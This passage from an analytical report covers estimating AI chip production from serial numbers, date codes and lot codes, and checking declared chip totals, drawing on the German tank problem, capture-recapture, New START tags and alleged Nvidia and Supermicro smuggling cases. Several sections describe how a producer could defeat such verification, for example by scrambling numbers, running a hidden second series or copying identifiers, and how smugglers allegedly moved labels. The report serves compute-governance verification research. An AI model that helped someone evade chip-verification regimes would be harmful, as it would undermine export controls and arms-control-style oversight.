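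**Repair shops** have the same bias toward older chips, and they also see too many from faulty batches. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes a firm that repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. If the firm recorded their serial numbers for a month, the 95% range would extend only 0.6% above the highest number. But this narrow range would be misleading, because the sample would leave out chips that have not yet failed. The estimate would also be of Nvidia's worldwide output, not of chips in China, because H100s smuggled into China come from the same production as those sold elsewhere.

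**Seized goods** come from smuggling operations that the authorities have found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled to China through 2025. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half may never have been publicly reported. Chips in a single seized shipment may also come from one order, so a thousand of them could provide little more information than one independent find.

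The labels on such goods may not match the hardware. Fortune (2026) reports that US prosecutors accuse a group of smuggling Supermicro servers to China and leaving dummies in a warehouse. The prosecutors claim that surveillance cameras filmed two people moving serial-number stickers onto the dummies' boxes. Moved stickers would mislead an inspector trying to locate the servers. They would matter less for an estimate of total output, because the manufacturer issued the numbers, but an analyst who found both a sticker and the server it came from would have to count them as one.

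Rented cloud machines are cheap to sample, but a customer who rents one server gets eight accelerators that may have come from the same lot. In the example, if the 20 modules came from three servers, each holding modules with neighboring serial numbers, the sample would effectively contain only three independent observations. The estimate would rise from 976,000 to 1.24 million, and the upper limit from 1.08 million to 2.5 million.

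The analyst can check whether serial numbers cluster by server by comparing the numbers within each server with those in other servers. If the numbers in one server are within a few hundred of one another, while different servers are hundreds of thousands apart, the analyst should count each server as one observation. Cloud companies also buy in large orders, so even separate servers from the same company may cover only a few short stretches of the series.

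Combining sources would help because they miss different chips. If rented machines have serial numbers up to 900,000 and repaired ones only up to 600,000, the repair data probably lags by about 300,000 serial numbers. The comparison can't show how many chips are missing from both sources.

### How analysts estimate chip output now

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of accelerator output based on serial numbers. Analysts use other methods. Epoch AI, for example, estimates output from revenue and likely prices, while SemiAnalysis' commercial *Accelerator & HBM Model* calculates it from equipment needs, wafer starts and packaging orders.

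Figures from Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, allow a rough check of Epoch AI's revenue method. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. Huang's figures were four million and three million, so the model was about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. An estimate from twenty random serial numbers in an unbroken series would be slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 5%, but nobody has shown that Nvidia numbers its accelerators in such a series.

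Serial numbers could be more useful where the financial evidence is weak. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google received 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000. If Google numbered them all in one series, the serial numbers of six random TPUs made in that quarter would give a range about as narrow. But outsiders would struggle to find a representative six.

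## How a producer could defeat the method

The worked example assumed a producer that numbers its accelerators in order and hides nothing. A producer that expects outsiders to collect its serial numbers could change these practices in several ways, most of them cheap.

A producer's choice of method would depend on whether it wanted to look smaller or larger. A company that had promised to make no more than a million chips would want outsiders to underestimate its output, while a government trying to impress its rivals would want them to overestimate it. Changing the unit numbers mostly makes estimates too high or useless. Making output look smaller usually requires hiding chips, which is harder.

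### Skipping numbers

The cheapest countermeasure is to leave some numbers unused, which takes a small change to the software that assigns them.

Starting from a high serial number would achieve little. If the first module is number 4,000,001, an analyst can use Goodman's formula for an unknown start, and with a sample of 20 modules the typical error rises only from 5% to 7%.

Irregular gaps would work better. Suppose each new number is higher than the last by a random step between 1 and 10, or 5.5 on average. A million modules would then take up about 5.5 million numbers, and the standard formula would estimate output at about 5.5 million. The sample would be evenly spread and usually pass Goodman's test. The London analysts could see the gaps in the German tank numbers because those gaps fell toward the end of each block of a hundred, but random gaps have no such pattern.

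The producer loses almost nothing. Its serial numbers are still unique and still rise with production, so it can recall a faulty batch by announcing a range of numbers.

An analyst can still measure growth when a producer skips serial numbers, provided the average step between them stays the same. Estimates of 1.1 million for one quarter and 2.2 million for the next would correctly show that output doubled, even if the real figures were 200,000 and 400,000. One reliable figure for the true total, perhaps from an executive's speech, would let the analyst calculate the average step and correct all the other estimates.

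An analyst could also estimate the average step from the serial numbers in a single server. If an assembler fills a server with eight modules made one after another, the highest and lowest numbers differ by 7 in an unbroken series, but by about 38 with these gaps. To prevent this, the producer would have to shuffle its modules before assembly or keep changing the average step.

Skipping numbers also gives a producer an excuse if outsiders find a serial number far above the output it has admitted to. It can reply that it skips numbers, and they could not refute this without knowing its numbering rules.

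### False date codes

A producer can print a false date about as easily as it can skip numbers. The mark "2035-CN" on Huawei's phone chip may have been a false date, since it indicates August 2020, when SMIC had not yet started making such chips. The producer can keep the true date in its own database, so a false one mostly inconveniences customers and repair shops that read a part's age from its label.

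False dates hide when a producer made its chips, but an analyst can still estimate the total if the serial numbers run in order. The false dates have to rise with the serial numbers, or an analyst who sorts the modules by serial number will notice dates that jump back and forth.

A careful producer could hide part of a quarter's output by postdating some of its chips. The example in the previous section had 336,000 modules from the third quarter of 2025. If the producer put a fourth-quarter date on the last 136,000, the analyst would estimate only 200,000 for the third quarter. But the other 136,000 would then appear in the fourth quarter, and the producer would have to postdate still more chips to hide them there. It can't postdate them by much, because a customer who receives a chip in October will notice a December date.

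A producer cannot credibly backdate a chip to before its design or its parts existed. The London analysts dated tanks from the inspectors' stamps on their components. An accelerator contains parts from several other companies, and any part dated later than the module would show that the module's date is false.

### Random and encrypted numbers

A producer can disguise its serial numbers to hide their order, but a simple disguise is easy to break. In the 1950s, American engineers marked their Jupiter-C rockets with a code based on the name of Huntsville, the Alabama city where they worked. They left out repeated letters and added an X for zero, so H stood for 1, U for 2, N for 3 and T for 4. Rocket 13 was therefore HN and rocket 24 was UT. With enough examples, an analyst could work out this kind of code because the underlying numbers still run in order. The last letter runs through the same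 cycle of ten before the letter in front of it changes, much as the month letters on German tires repeated every year.

A producer can assign serial numbers at random, which leaves no order to discover. It draws each number from a very long list, checks that the number is unused, and records in a private table which module received it. Alternatively, it can keep counting in order and encrypt each number with a secret key, so that anyone without the key sees only digits that look random.

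A producer that assigns serial numbers at random must draw them from a range much larger than its output. If it drew a million numbers from the range 1 to 1.2 million, the tank formula would give about 1.2 million, which is only 20% too high. With fourteen digits, the formula would estimate the 100 trillion possible numbers instead of the number of chips. Even if the producer didn't check for duplicates, the chance of any among a million random fourteen-digit numbers would be about 0.5%. Nvidia's thirteen-digit serial numbers would already be long enough.

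The main drawback of scrambling serial numbers is inconvenience. A producer could no longer recall cards by serial-number range and would have to publish a list or ask customers to look up each card. It would also have to protect the table or key used to decode the numbers, since anyone who stole it could learn the producer's total output at once.

Even the lookup service could reveal how many chips were made. Suppose a warranty website tells visitors whether a serial number is valid, and the numbers have ten digits. With a million chips, one possible number in 10,000 is valid. An outsider who tried a million random numbers would find about 100 valid ones and could estimate the total with an error of about 10%. The producer could prevent this by limiting searches or by using fourteen-digit numbers, so that only one guess in 100 million would succeed.

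### Estimating from repeated sightings

If the serial numbers are truly random, a single number contains no information about the total. Analysts can still recognize a chip they have seen before, so they can estimate the total with capture-recapture, the method biologists use to count fish in a lake.

Suppose an analyst records n₁ serial numbers in spring and n₂ in autumn, and finds r chips in both samples. The spring sample should make up the same share of the autumn sample as of all chips, so r/n₂ is about n₁/N. Solving for N gives

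N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / r

With one million chips and two samples of 10,000, about 100 chips should appear in both. That number varies by chance by about its square root, or 10, so the typical error in the estimated total is about 10%.

With two samples of 1,000, only about one chip on average would appear in both. There is a 37% chance that none would, in which case the formula would give no estimate and the analyst could conclude with 95% confidence only that there were more than about 330,000 chips. There is an 18% chance that two would, and the estimate would then be half the true number. If the serial numbers had been in order, a sample of twenty chips would have given a typical error of 5%.

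Getting 20,000 readings would also be difficult. The analyst cannot buy the chips in the first sample, because they could not then appear in the second, so the readings have to come from chips that stay in use. The repair firm that handles up to 500 Nvidia chips a month would need at least 20 months to record 10,000.

The method also requires every chip to have the same chance of appearing in the second sample, whether or not it was in the first. If both samples came from rented machines, and customers could rent only 200,000 of the million chips, the samples would share about 500 chips. The method would then estimate a total of 200,000 chips, with an apparent error of only 4% or 5%. Repair records would also make the estimate too low if a chip that has failed once is more likely to fail again.

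The producer could prevent even this if outsiders had to rely on software to read the numbers. Its driver could give each customer a differently scrambled identifier for the same chip, which only the producer could unscramble.

### Estimating from shared lot codes

A producer that randomizes its unit numbers may leave the lot codes readable, or scramble them in a way that still gives every chip in a lot the same code. This scrambling hides the order of the lots, but an analyst can still see when two chips come from the same lot.

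If k chips come at random from L lots of equal size, they form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has one chance in L of sharing a lot. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore

k(k − 1)/2L

With 1,000 lots, 200 random chips form 19,900 pairs, and about 20 of those pairs should match, meaning both chips come from the same lot. (Three chips from the same lot count as three matching pairs.) The analyst estimates the number of lots by dividing 19,900 by the number of matches, so 16 matches would give about 1,240 lots and 24 would give about 830. The typical error is about 22%. Converting lots into chips introduces a separate error, typically 13%, because the yield is uncertain, and the combined error would be about 26%.

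Matching lots takes far fewer chips than matching individual units. If each lot provides about a thousand chips, a new find is about a thousand times as likely to share a lot with an earlier one as to be the same chip. The table gives the sample an analyst would need for a typical error of 10%, assuming 1,000 chips per lot and ignoring the uncertainty about yield:

| What the analyst can read | Sample needed if the producer made 1 million chips | Sample needed if it made 10 million |
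|---|---|---|
| Unit numbers in order | 9 | 9 |
| Scrambled lot codes that chips from one lot share | about 450 | about 1,400 |
| Random unit numbers | 20,000, in two samples of 10,000 | about 63,000, in two samples |

This estimate can be far too low when chips in the same server come from the same lot. Suppose the 200 chips came from 25 servers, each filled with eight chips from a single lot. Each server would contain 28 matching pairs, adding about 700 matches to the 20 expected by chance, and the analyst would estimate fewer than 30 lots instead of 1,000. Using one chip from each server would remove these matches but leave only 25 chips, which would probably include no match. The analyst needs chips from 200 different servers, which would cost about $56 million at the prices in the previous section.

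Large orders create the same problem on a bigger scale, since a cloud company's servers may all come from a few weeks of production. Counting only matches between chips from different owners would avoid this. But if one owner bought early and another late, their chips would rarely come from the same production lot, and the estimate would be too high.

Differences in yield between lots have a smaller effect. If half the lots yielded 50% working dies and the other half 80%, the estimate would be about 5% too low, because chips from the higher-yield lots would match more often.

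A producer can stop the leak by giving every chip its own code and recording the chip's lot only in its own database. It could also mislead analysts by giving each group of three lots the same code, so that they would estimate a third of the true number of lots. It would then have to recall all three lots whenever one was faulty, unless it kept a more precise record for itself. Sharing codes between lots is one of the few cheap ways to make output look smaller.

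### Removing and forging labels

Omitting the marks hides more than scrambling them, but it makes repairs and recalls much harder. A producer could reduce this difficulty by storing the number in the chip, where only its own equipment could read it. Other companies' marks would remain on the memory and circuit-board parts, and a laboratory could still identify the die.

Smugglers have already removed and altered labels on AI hardware to hide where the chips went. A producer would instead want to hide how many chips exist, but the smuggling cases show that false labels take little effort.

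In an early report from late 2024, relayed by Saleem in *NVIDIA Asks Super Micro Computer (SMCI) To Investigate*, the technology news site The Information said that the US Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to find out how its restricted chips were reaching China. According to the report, Nvidia asked its large distributors, including Supermicro and Dell, to spot-check their customers. It was particularly concerned that some users in China had forged the serial numbers of their servers.

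In a complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, prosecutors allege that people working for him in American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with labels for a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* adds that the shipping papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. The new labels probably would not have changed the serial number that software reads from the board, which Nvidia's manual describes as unchangeable.

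The best-documented case involves dummy Supermicro servers. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as a front for buyers in China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants staged thousands of non-working copies to fool the manufacturer's inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, the broker Ting-Wei Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them.

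Besides the stickers, Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes allegations that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Another defendant, Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.

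The dummies did not work, so they would not have fooled an inspector who switched on the servers and read the serial numbers electronically. Inspectors can also find missing chips by comparing shipments with the machines on site. Epoch AI quotes a press report that Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the sites of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000.

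Correct labels do not help when the people who check them are dishonest. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes a scheme that apparently involved no altered labels. Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold servers containing these GPUs only to approved buyers, and an order of eight or more triggered an inspection. A trading firm ordered 130 and showed the inspectors a site that could not have run them, but nobody objected. Prosecutors allege that an Nvidia sales manager told headquarters the inspection was complete, and that 74 of the servers reached China. A chipmaker's private table of serial numbers would be just as unreliable as evidence if its staff were willing to falsify it.

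Forged numbers can distort an estimate of total output in either direction. An invented number can inflate the estimate by raising the sample maximum. If one of the 20 modules in the previous section had a false number of 3,000,000, the estimate would rise from 976,000 to 3.15 million, although the gap below that number would look suspicious. Copied numbers make different chips look like the same one, which lowers a capture-recapture estimate. If copying added 50 false repeats to the 100 genuine ones in the two samples of 10,000, the estimate would fall from a million to about 667,000.

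### A second series

If a producer numbers some chips in a separate series that the analyst never sees, no statistical correction can recover them. Suppose a producer has made 1.0 million accelerators in a series that it sells openly and another 0.5 million in a separate series for secret data centers. Serial numbers from twenty of the openly sold accelerators would give an estimate of about 1.0 million, with a typical error of 5%. Ten thousand serial numbers would typically give an estimate within about a hundred of 1.0 million, which would still be half a million below the true total. Estimates based on repeated sightings or shared lot codes would also miss the secret series.

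An analyst could not detect uneven sampling from the uncertainty range. Simon points out that his Bayesian calculation leaves out the possibility that some tanks were less likely to be captured than others. The separate series for V-2 test rockets misled the wartime analysts in this way, apparently without any intention to deceive.

Deliberately hiding accelerators under a separate numbering series is expensive, although the numbering itself costs nothing. The producer has to keep the hidden accelerators off the resale market, repair them itself, and rely on everyone who builds or runs them to keep quiet. It also loses the revenue from selling them, unless the buyer is a government or another customer that can keep the secret.

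Hidden chips still require memory and wafers. Half a million accelerators with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory each need four million stacks, almost a third of the 13 million that Huawei and its suppliers had collected from abroad. Memory makers would have records of such deliveries. The wafers are easier to hide. At 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 65%, half a million accelerators with one die each need only about 13,000 wafers, about eight days' output for a fab that processes 50,000 a month.

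A leak could also reveal the hidden series. Suppose a hidden chip is a hundred times less likely than a visible one to reach the analyst. About one in 200 of the sampled chips would then be hidden ones, and the analyst would need about 600 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single hidden chip would prove that the second series existed, if the analyst recognized it as different, but would give only a very rough idea of the series' length. If the chip's serial number was 50,000 and the series started at 1, the 95% range for the length would run from 50,000 to a million.

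Evidence from smuggling suggests that many hidden chips would go undetected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the chips diverted to China have been detected (range 10% to 80%), based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also argues that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. Finding one chip from a secret series could have a similar effect, because investigators would know what to ask its producer and suppliers.

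### Whether concealment is trivial

A producer can easily defeat the method if analysts have only the board's serial number to work from. A few lines of software can replace the ordered numbers with random ones, and no calculation can recover the original order.

The German codes for tank makers were mostly random, but Allied analysts still identified the makers from other marks, such as nameplates and inspectors' stamps. Hiding one mark on a chip likewise does little if other marks contain the same information. A chipmaker would also have to check the package text, lot code, fused identifier, network cards and server label.

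If the army had assigned chassis numbers at random from a long list, the nameplates would still have shown who built a tank, but not how many that maker had built. The analysts would have had to estimate output from gearboxes, guns and wheel molds. To close off those sources, the army would have needed dozens of suppliers to change their numbering.

An AI chipmaker has fewer suppliers to worry about, but some are foreign companies that it does not control. If a foreign memory maker numbered its stacks in order, each accelerator would contain eight serial numbers that the chipmaker could not randomize. It is unclear whether memory makers number their stacks this way, and the numbers could also include stacks sold to other customers. A government whose chips came from an entirely domestic supply chain could order every company in it to use random serial numbers.

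If a producer began scrambling its serial numbers, accelerators that customers already own would keep their old ones, so analysts could still estimate production up to the date of the change if the old numbers run in order. The change would be obvious to anyone who compared old and new labels, but it would not prove bad intent, because the company could honestly say it had made the change for security.

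## Checking a declared output against sampled chips

Random serial numbers prevent an analyst from estimating a producer's output, but an inspector can still test a figure that the producer has declared. The inspector can refute the declaration by finding a single chip that should not exist if it is true.

### Testing a declared total

In the worked example, the highest serial number among 20 modules was 930,000. Suppose the producer declared that it made 900,000 modules and numbered them from 1 without gaps. Module 930,000 could not exist if both statements were true, so inspectors can tell without any estimation that at least one is false. The producer has to declare its numbering rule along with its total, because otherwise it could explain the high serial number by saying it had skipped some numbers.

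Dates and lots can contradict a declaration in the same way. If the producer declares 250,000 modules for the third quarter of 2025, two modules from that quarter numbered 618,000 and 922,000 would refute it, since the producer must have assigned at least 304,001 numbers that quarter. This works only if the date code and the serial number refer to the same stage of production. A chip dated August would contradict a producer's claim to have stopped in June, and a chip from lot 1,040 would contradict a declaration of 1,000 lots numbered from 1.

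These contradictions hold even if the sample is biased. A repair shop or a smuggler's warehouse may have an unrepresentative selection of chips, but no sample drawn from 900,000 modules numbered consecutively from 1 can include number 930,000.

An exaggerated total is harder to refute than an understated one. If a government had made the two million modules it declared, the chance that 20 random serial numbers are all 930,000 or lower would be 0.465^20, or about one in 4.5 million. But inspectors would also see only low numbers if the newest modules had not yet reached the places they sampled.

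The declaration also has to define what it counts, and companies' public statements are often too vague. Amazon said it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI had to decide whether "landed" meant delivered or running, and whether the figure described the end of December or the day in February when Amazon published it. Cambricon's published counts cover every product it makes. Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of the units Cambricon sold in 2025 were cheap chips for small devices, which brought in less than 0.1% of its revenue.

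### Testing a complete list

A producer could instead declare the identifier of every chip it has made. An inspector who obtains a chip can then check its identifier against the list. If a genuine chip is missing from the list, the producer has made at least one chip that it did not declare. The identifiers do not have to be in order, so randomizing them would not help the producer evade the check.

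The producer has to hand over its list of serial numbers before the inspectors choose their chips, or it could add missing numbers afterward. The inspectors also need to rule out innocent explanations for a missing number. The chip could be a counterfeit, which is not part of the producer's output, or the producer could have left it off the list by mistake. Such mistakes become a problem in large samples. If the producer accidentally left out one chip in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 would have a 26% chance of including at least one omitted chip.

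The number of chips that inspectors need depends on the undeclared share of all chips, written f. A random chip is on the list with probability 1 − f, so n random chips are all on the list with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one undeclared chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the chips are undeclared, a sample of 28 has a 94.8% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 29 has a 95.3% chance.

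| Undeclared share of all chips | Sample for a 95% chance of detection | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These samples are far smaller than the 20,000 readings that capture-recapture would need for a producer with a million randomly numbered chips. The sample size needed depends on the undeclared share, not on the total number of chips. As the total grows, a hidden data center of a given size becomes a smaller share and takes a larger sample to detect. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is 10% of a million chips, which requires a sample of 29, but only 0.5% of 20 million, which requires about 600.

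The formula assumes that undeclared chips are as likely as any others to reach the inspectors. Suppose a state lists a million chips at declared sites and keeps another 100,000 at a secret site. Inspectors who can visit only the declared sites could read all one million numbers without finding anything wrong. A clean sample of 299 supports the conclusion that less than 1% of the chips they could have drawn are undeclared. It provides no evidence about chips that never leave a secret site, as in a hidden series, and a larger sample would not help.

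A producer could also give undeclared chips the serial numbers of declared ones. Suppose it has made a million declared chips and 100,000 undeclared ones. If the undeclared chips had their own numbers, a random sample of 32 chips would have a 95% chance of including one. If they had copied numbers, inspectors would notice only when they drew both chips with the same number, and they would need a sample of about 6,000 for the same chance. A list that also gave each chip's location would reduce the sample to 32 again, because a copied number would usually turn up in the wrong place.

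Another trick would be to list chips that don't exist and save their numbers for undeclared chips. To detect this, inspectors can choose random entries from the list and ask to see the chips. The same formula applies, so if 10% of the entries were false, 29 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### Identifiers in arms control

Arms-control researchers worked out this reasoning for weapons in the 1980s. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) note that a complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a limit, because a single sighting proves a violation. If a treaty allows 500 missiles, seeing one doesn't show that the limit has been exceeded. They proposed making exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons and attaching one to each weapon. This would turn the limit into a ban on untagged weapons, so finding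 one would be strong evidence of a violation.

In their example of a limit on troops, the inspecting side supplies the tags and changes the design from time to time to catch copies, but a chipmaker issues its own serial numbers and could issue more at any time.

The tag also has to be on a part that is valuable and hard to remove. Fetter and Garwin point out that if a tank's fender carried a permanent tag, the owner could unbolt the fender and use it to move one tank after another, so they preferred to tag the turret. Unlike the serial-number stickers that smugglers allegedly moved with a hair dryer, an identifier fused into the die is more like a tag on the turret.

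Under the New START treaty, in force from 2011 until February 2026, each American and Russian intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier. Inspectors could check these identifiers on up to 18 visits a year. The notification format published by the U.S. Department of Defense required a party reporting a change to give the identifiers of the weapons involved, the change in their number and the new total. The treaty did not limit non-deployed missiles, but Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says the parties still had to label them and keep them at specified places, to reduce concern about hidden stocks.

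The identifiers were not always easy to read. According to the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013), American and Russian delegates discussed how to copy the identifier of a submarine's missile onto its launcher so that inspectors could read it. Accelerators in a working server are also hard to reach, but software can report their serial numbers without anyone opening the case.

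New START also shows how much such a system depends on consent. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the identifiers were of little use once inspectors could no longer visit and the notifications stopped.

Inspectors can search places instead of sampling weapons. Fetter and Garwin imagine 100 untagged missiles hidden in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of locating any missile there. With four inspections a year, the inspectors have an 80% chance of finding at least one missile within two years, however many the treaty allows. The 80% figure assumes that the missiles are spread out. If all 100 were in one spot, eight inspections would have at most an 8% chance of covering it. A producer hiding chips would probably keep them together, since training a large AI model takes many connected accelerators.

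*Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* explains that states may also refuse to have standard tags on nuclear warheads because of concerns about safety and intrusiveness. It revives an early-1990s proposal for a "Buddy Tag", which is kept separate from the warhead. Inspectors arrive at short notice and check that there is a tag for every warhead. This could suit data centers whose owners do not want outsiders touching their machines. It would not help with a secret site, and Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016), in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, write that there is "no silver bullet" for warheads outside the verification system.

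### Proposals to register AI chips

Researchers have proposed similar systems for AI chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that inspectors check how chips had been used for training, and that governments monitor the supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. In 2024 a group that included Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim proposed giving each chip a unique identifier and having producers and sellers report transfers to an international registry. Of the treaty proposals described at the start of the report, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have chipmakers report production volumes, which inspectors could test against the serial numbers, dates and lots of sampled chips. The draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have states register their clusters, which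 would help most if the register also listed the identifier of every chip.

One objection to such checks is their cost. In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin (1990) considered a European treaty that might cover more than 140,000 weapons in 21 countries, and thought that monitoring them with human inspectors alone would be extremely difficult, expensive and intrusive. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million leading AI chips, more than 140 times as many. But a list costs the producer little, because it already keeps such records, and inspectors need only a sample. Buying 299 servers to read one chip from each would cost about $84 million at the prices in the worked example, but inspectors with access could read the serial numbers on site.

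Inspectors can get access to some chips more easily than others. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's five largest cloud customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Agreements with five companies could therefore open roughly half of Nvidia's new chips to inspection. The rest go to many smaller buyers, and smuggled chips come mostly from these buyers.

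The second objection is commercial secrecy. A list of every chip reveals exactly how many a company has made, and adding locations reveals who its customers are. To limit this for tanks, Fetter and Garwin describe having the owner give its list to a neutral judge, who only answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether tank number 1197 may be in zone 11. They also suggest replacing the judge with cryptography. A producer could publish hashes of its serial numbers, and an inspector holding a chip could hash its number and look for a match. This would not protect thirteen-digit serial numbers like Nvidia's, because a single modern graphics card could hash all ten trillion possibilities in under an hour. The producer would need much longer identifiers, and anyone could still count the entries on the list.

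Forgery is the hardest problem. Anyone can copy a printed number, but a chip could contain a secret key and use it to answer a random challenge, which would prove its identity without revealing the key. Fetter and Garwin suggested putting keys in shielded microchips to stop people copying electronic tags. Such keys would stop a smuggler who had only the stickers from faking a chip's identity. A dishonest producer could still put the same key in two chips, unless the inspectors installed the keys themselves. They would need access to the factory to do that, and with that access they could count the chips directly.

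### Estimates from revenue and components

Without a list to test, outsiders can still compare a company's statements with estimates such as Epoch AI's. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. It puts the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2024 between $25,000 and $32,000, so $10 billion of revenue from those chips could mean 312,500 to 400,000 of them.

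The ranges are wider where the evidence is weaker. A January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data gives 791,000 H100s and H200s for the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% range from 15% below that figure to 18% above it. The estimate for Google's new TPU v6e in the same quarter is 40,000, with a range from 16,000 to 72,000. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei. It calls its ranges for Huawei's chips "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally.

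Even a range can miss the true figure. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an earlier edition of Epoch AI's method, gave a range of two to three million for Amazon's Trainium2, well above the number Amazon disclosed. It estimated that two large data centers held 1.3 million of the chips, about half of the total. Epoch AI later reduced its estimate for the two sites to about one million, which is nearly three-quarters of Amazon's figure. The first estimate was therefore too high both because it overcounted the chips at the two sites and because it understated their share of the total.

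Epoch AI also estimates the supply of components. It calculates how many wafers TSMC sold by dividing the revenue from each process by a price per wafer, which is $17,000 to $22,000 for the 3 nm process. Its 2025 estimates were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. Epoch AI notes that quarterly figures are less reliable than annual ones because they also depend on assumptions about manufacturing delays and when Nvidia built up its inventory. The component estimates are only a partial check on the revenue method, because Epoch AI uses its revenue-based chip counts to calculate how many components each company used.

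Serial numbers could provide a more independent check, because the errors that distort a serial-number estimate, such as skipped numbers, are unrelated to those that distort a revenue estimate, such as an incorrect price. If both methods gave about the same total, it would be unlikely that unrelated errors had caused the match. However, both methods would miss chips that a company made in a separate series for a secret customer without reporting the revenue.

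A serial-number estimate well above the revenue estimate could mean that the producer skipped numbers, held unsold stock, or charged less than analysts assumed. A serial-number estimate well below it could mean that the sample lacked recent chips, that the producer used a second series of serial numbers, or that prices were higher than assumed.

Serial numbers might have resolved the discrepancy between Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million Blackwells and Nvidia's own figure of three million. If Nvidia's figure was right and it had numbered these chips from 1 in a single unbroken series, 20 randomly chosen chips would have had a 96% chance of including a number above 2.54 million. Such a number would have shown that Epoch AI's estimate was too low.

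Larger disagreements would take fewer chips to settle. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output run from 200,000 to 805,000 Ascends. If Huawei had numbered that year's chips from 1 and the highest estimate was right, a random sample of three would have a 98% chance of including a chip numbered above 200,000. Analysts would first have to learn how Huawei numbers its Ascends and check that the two estimates count the same chips.
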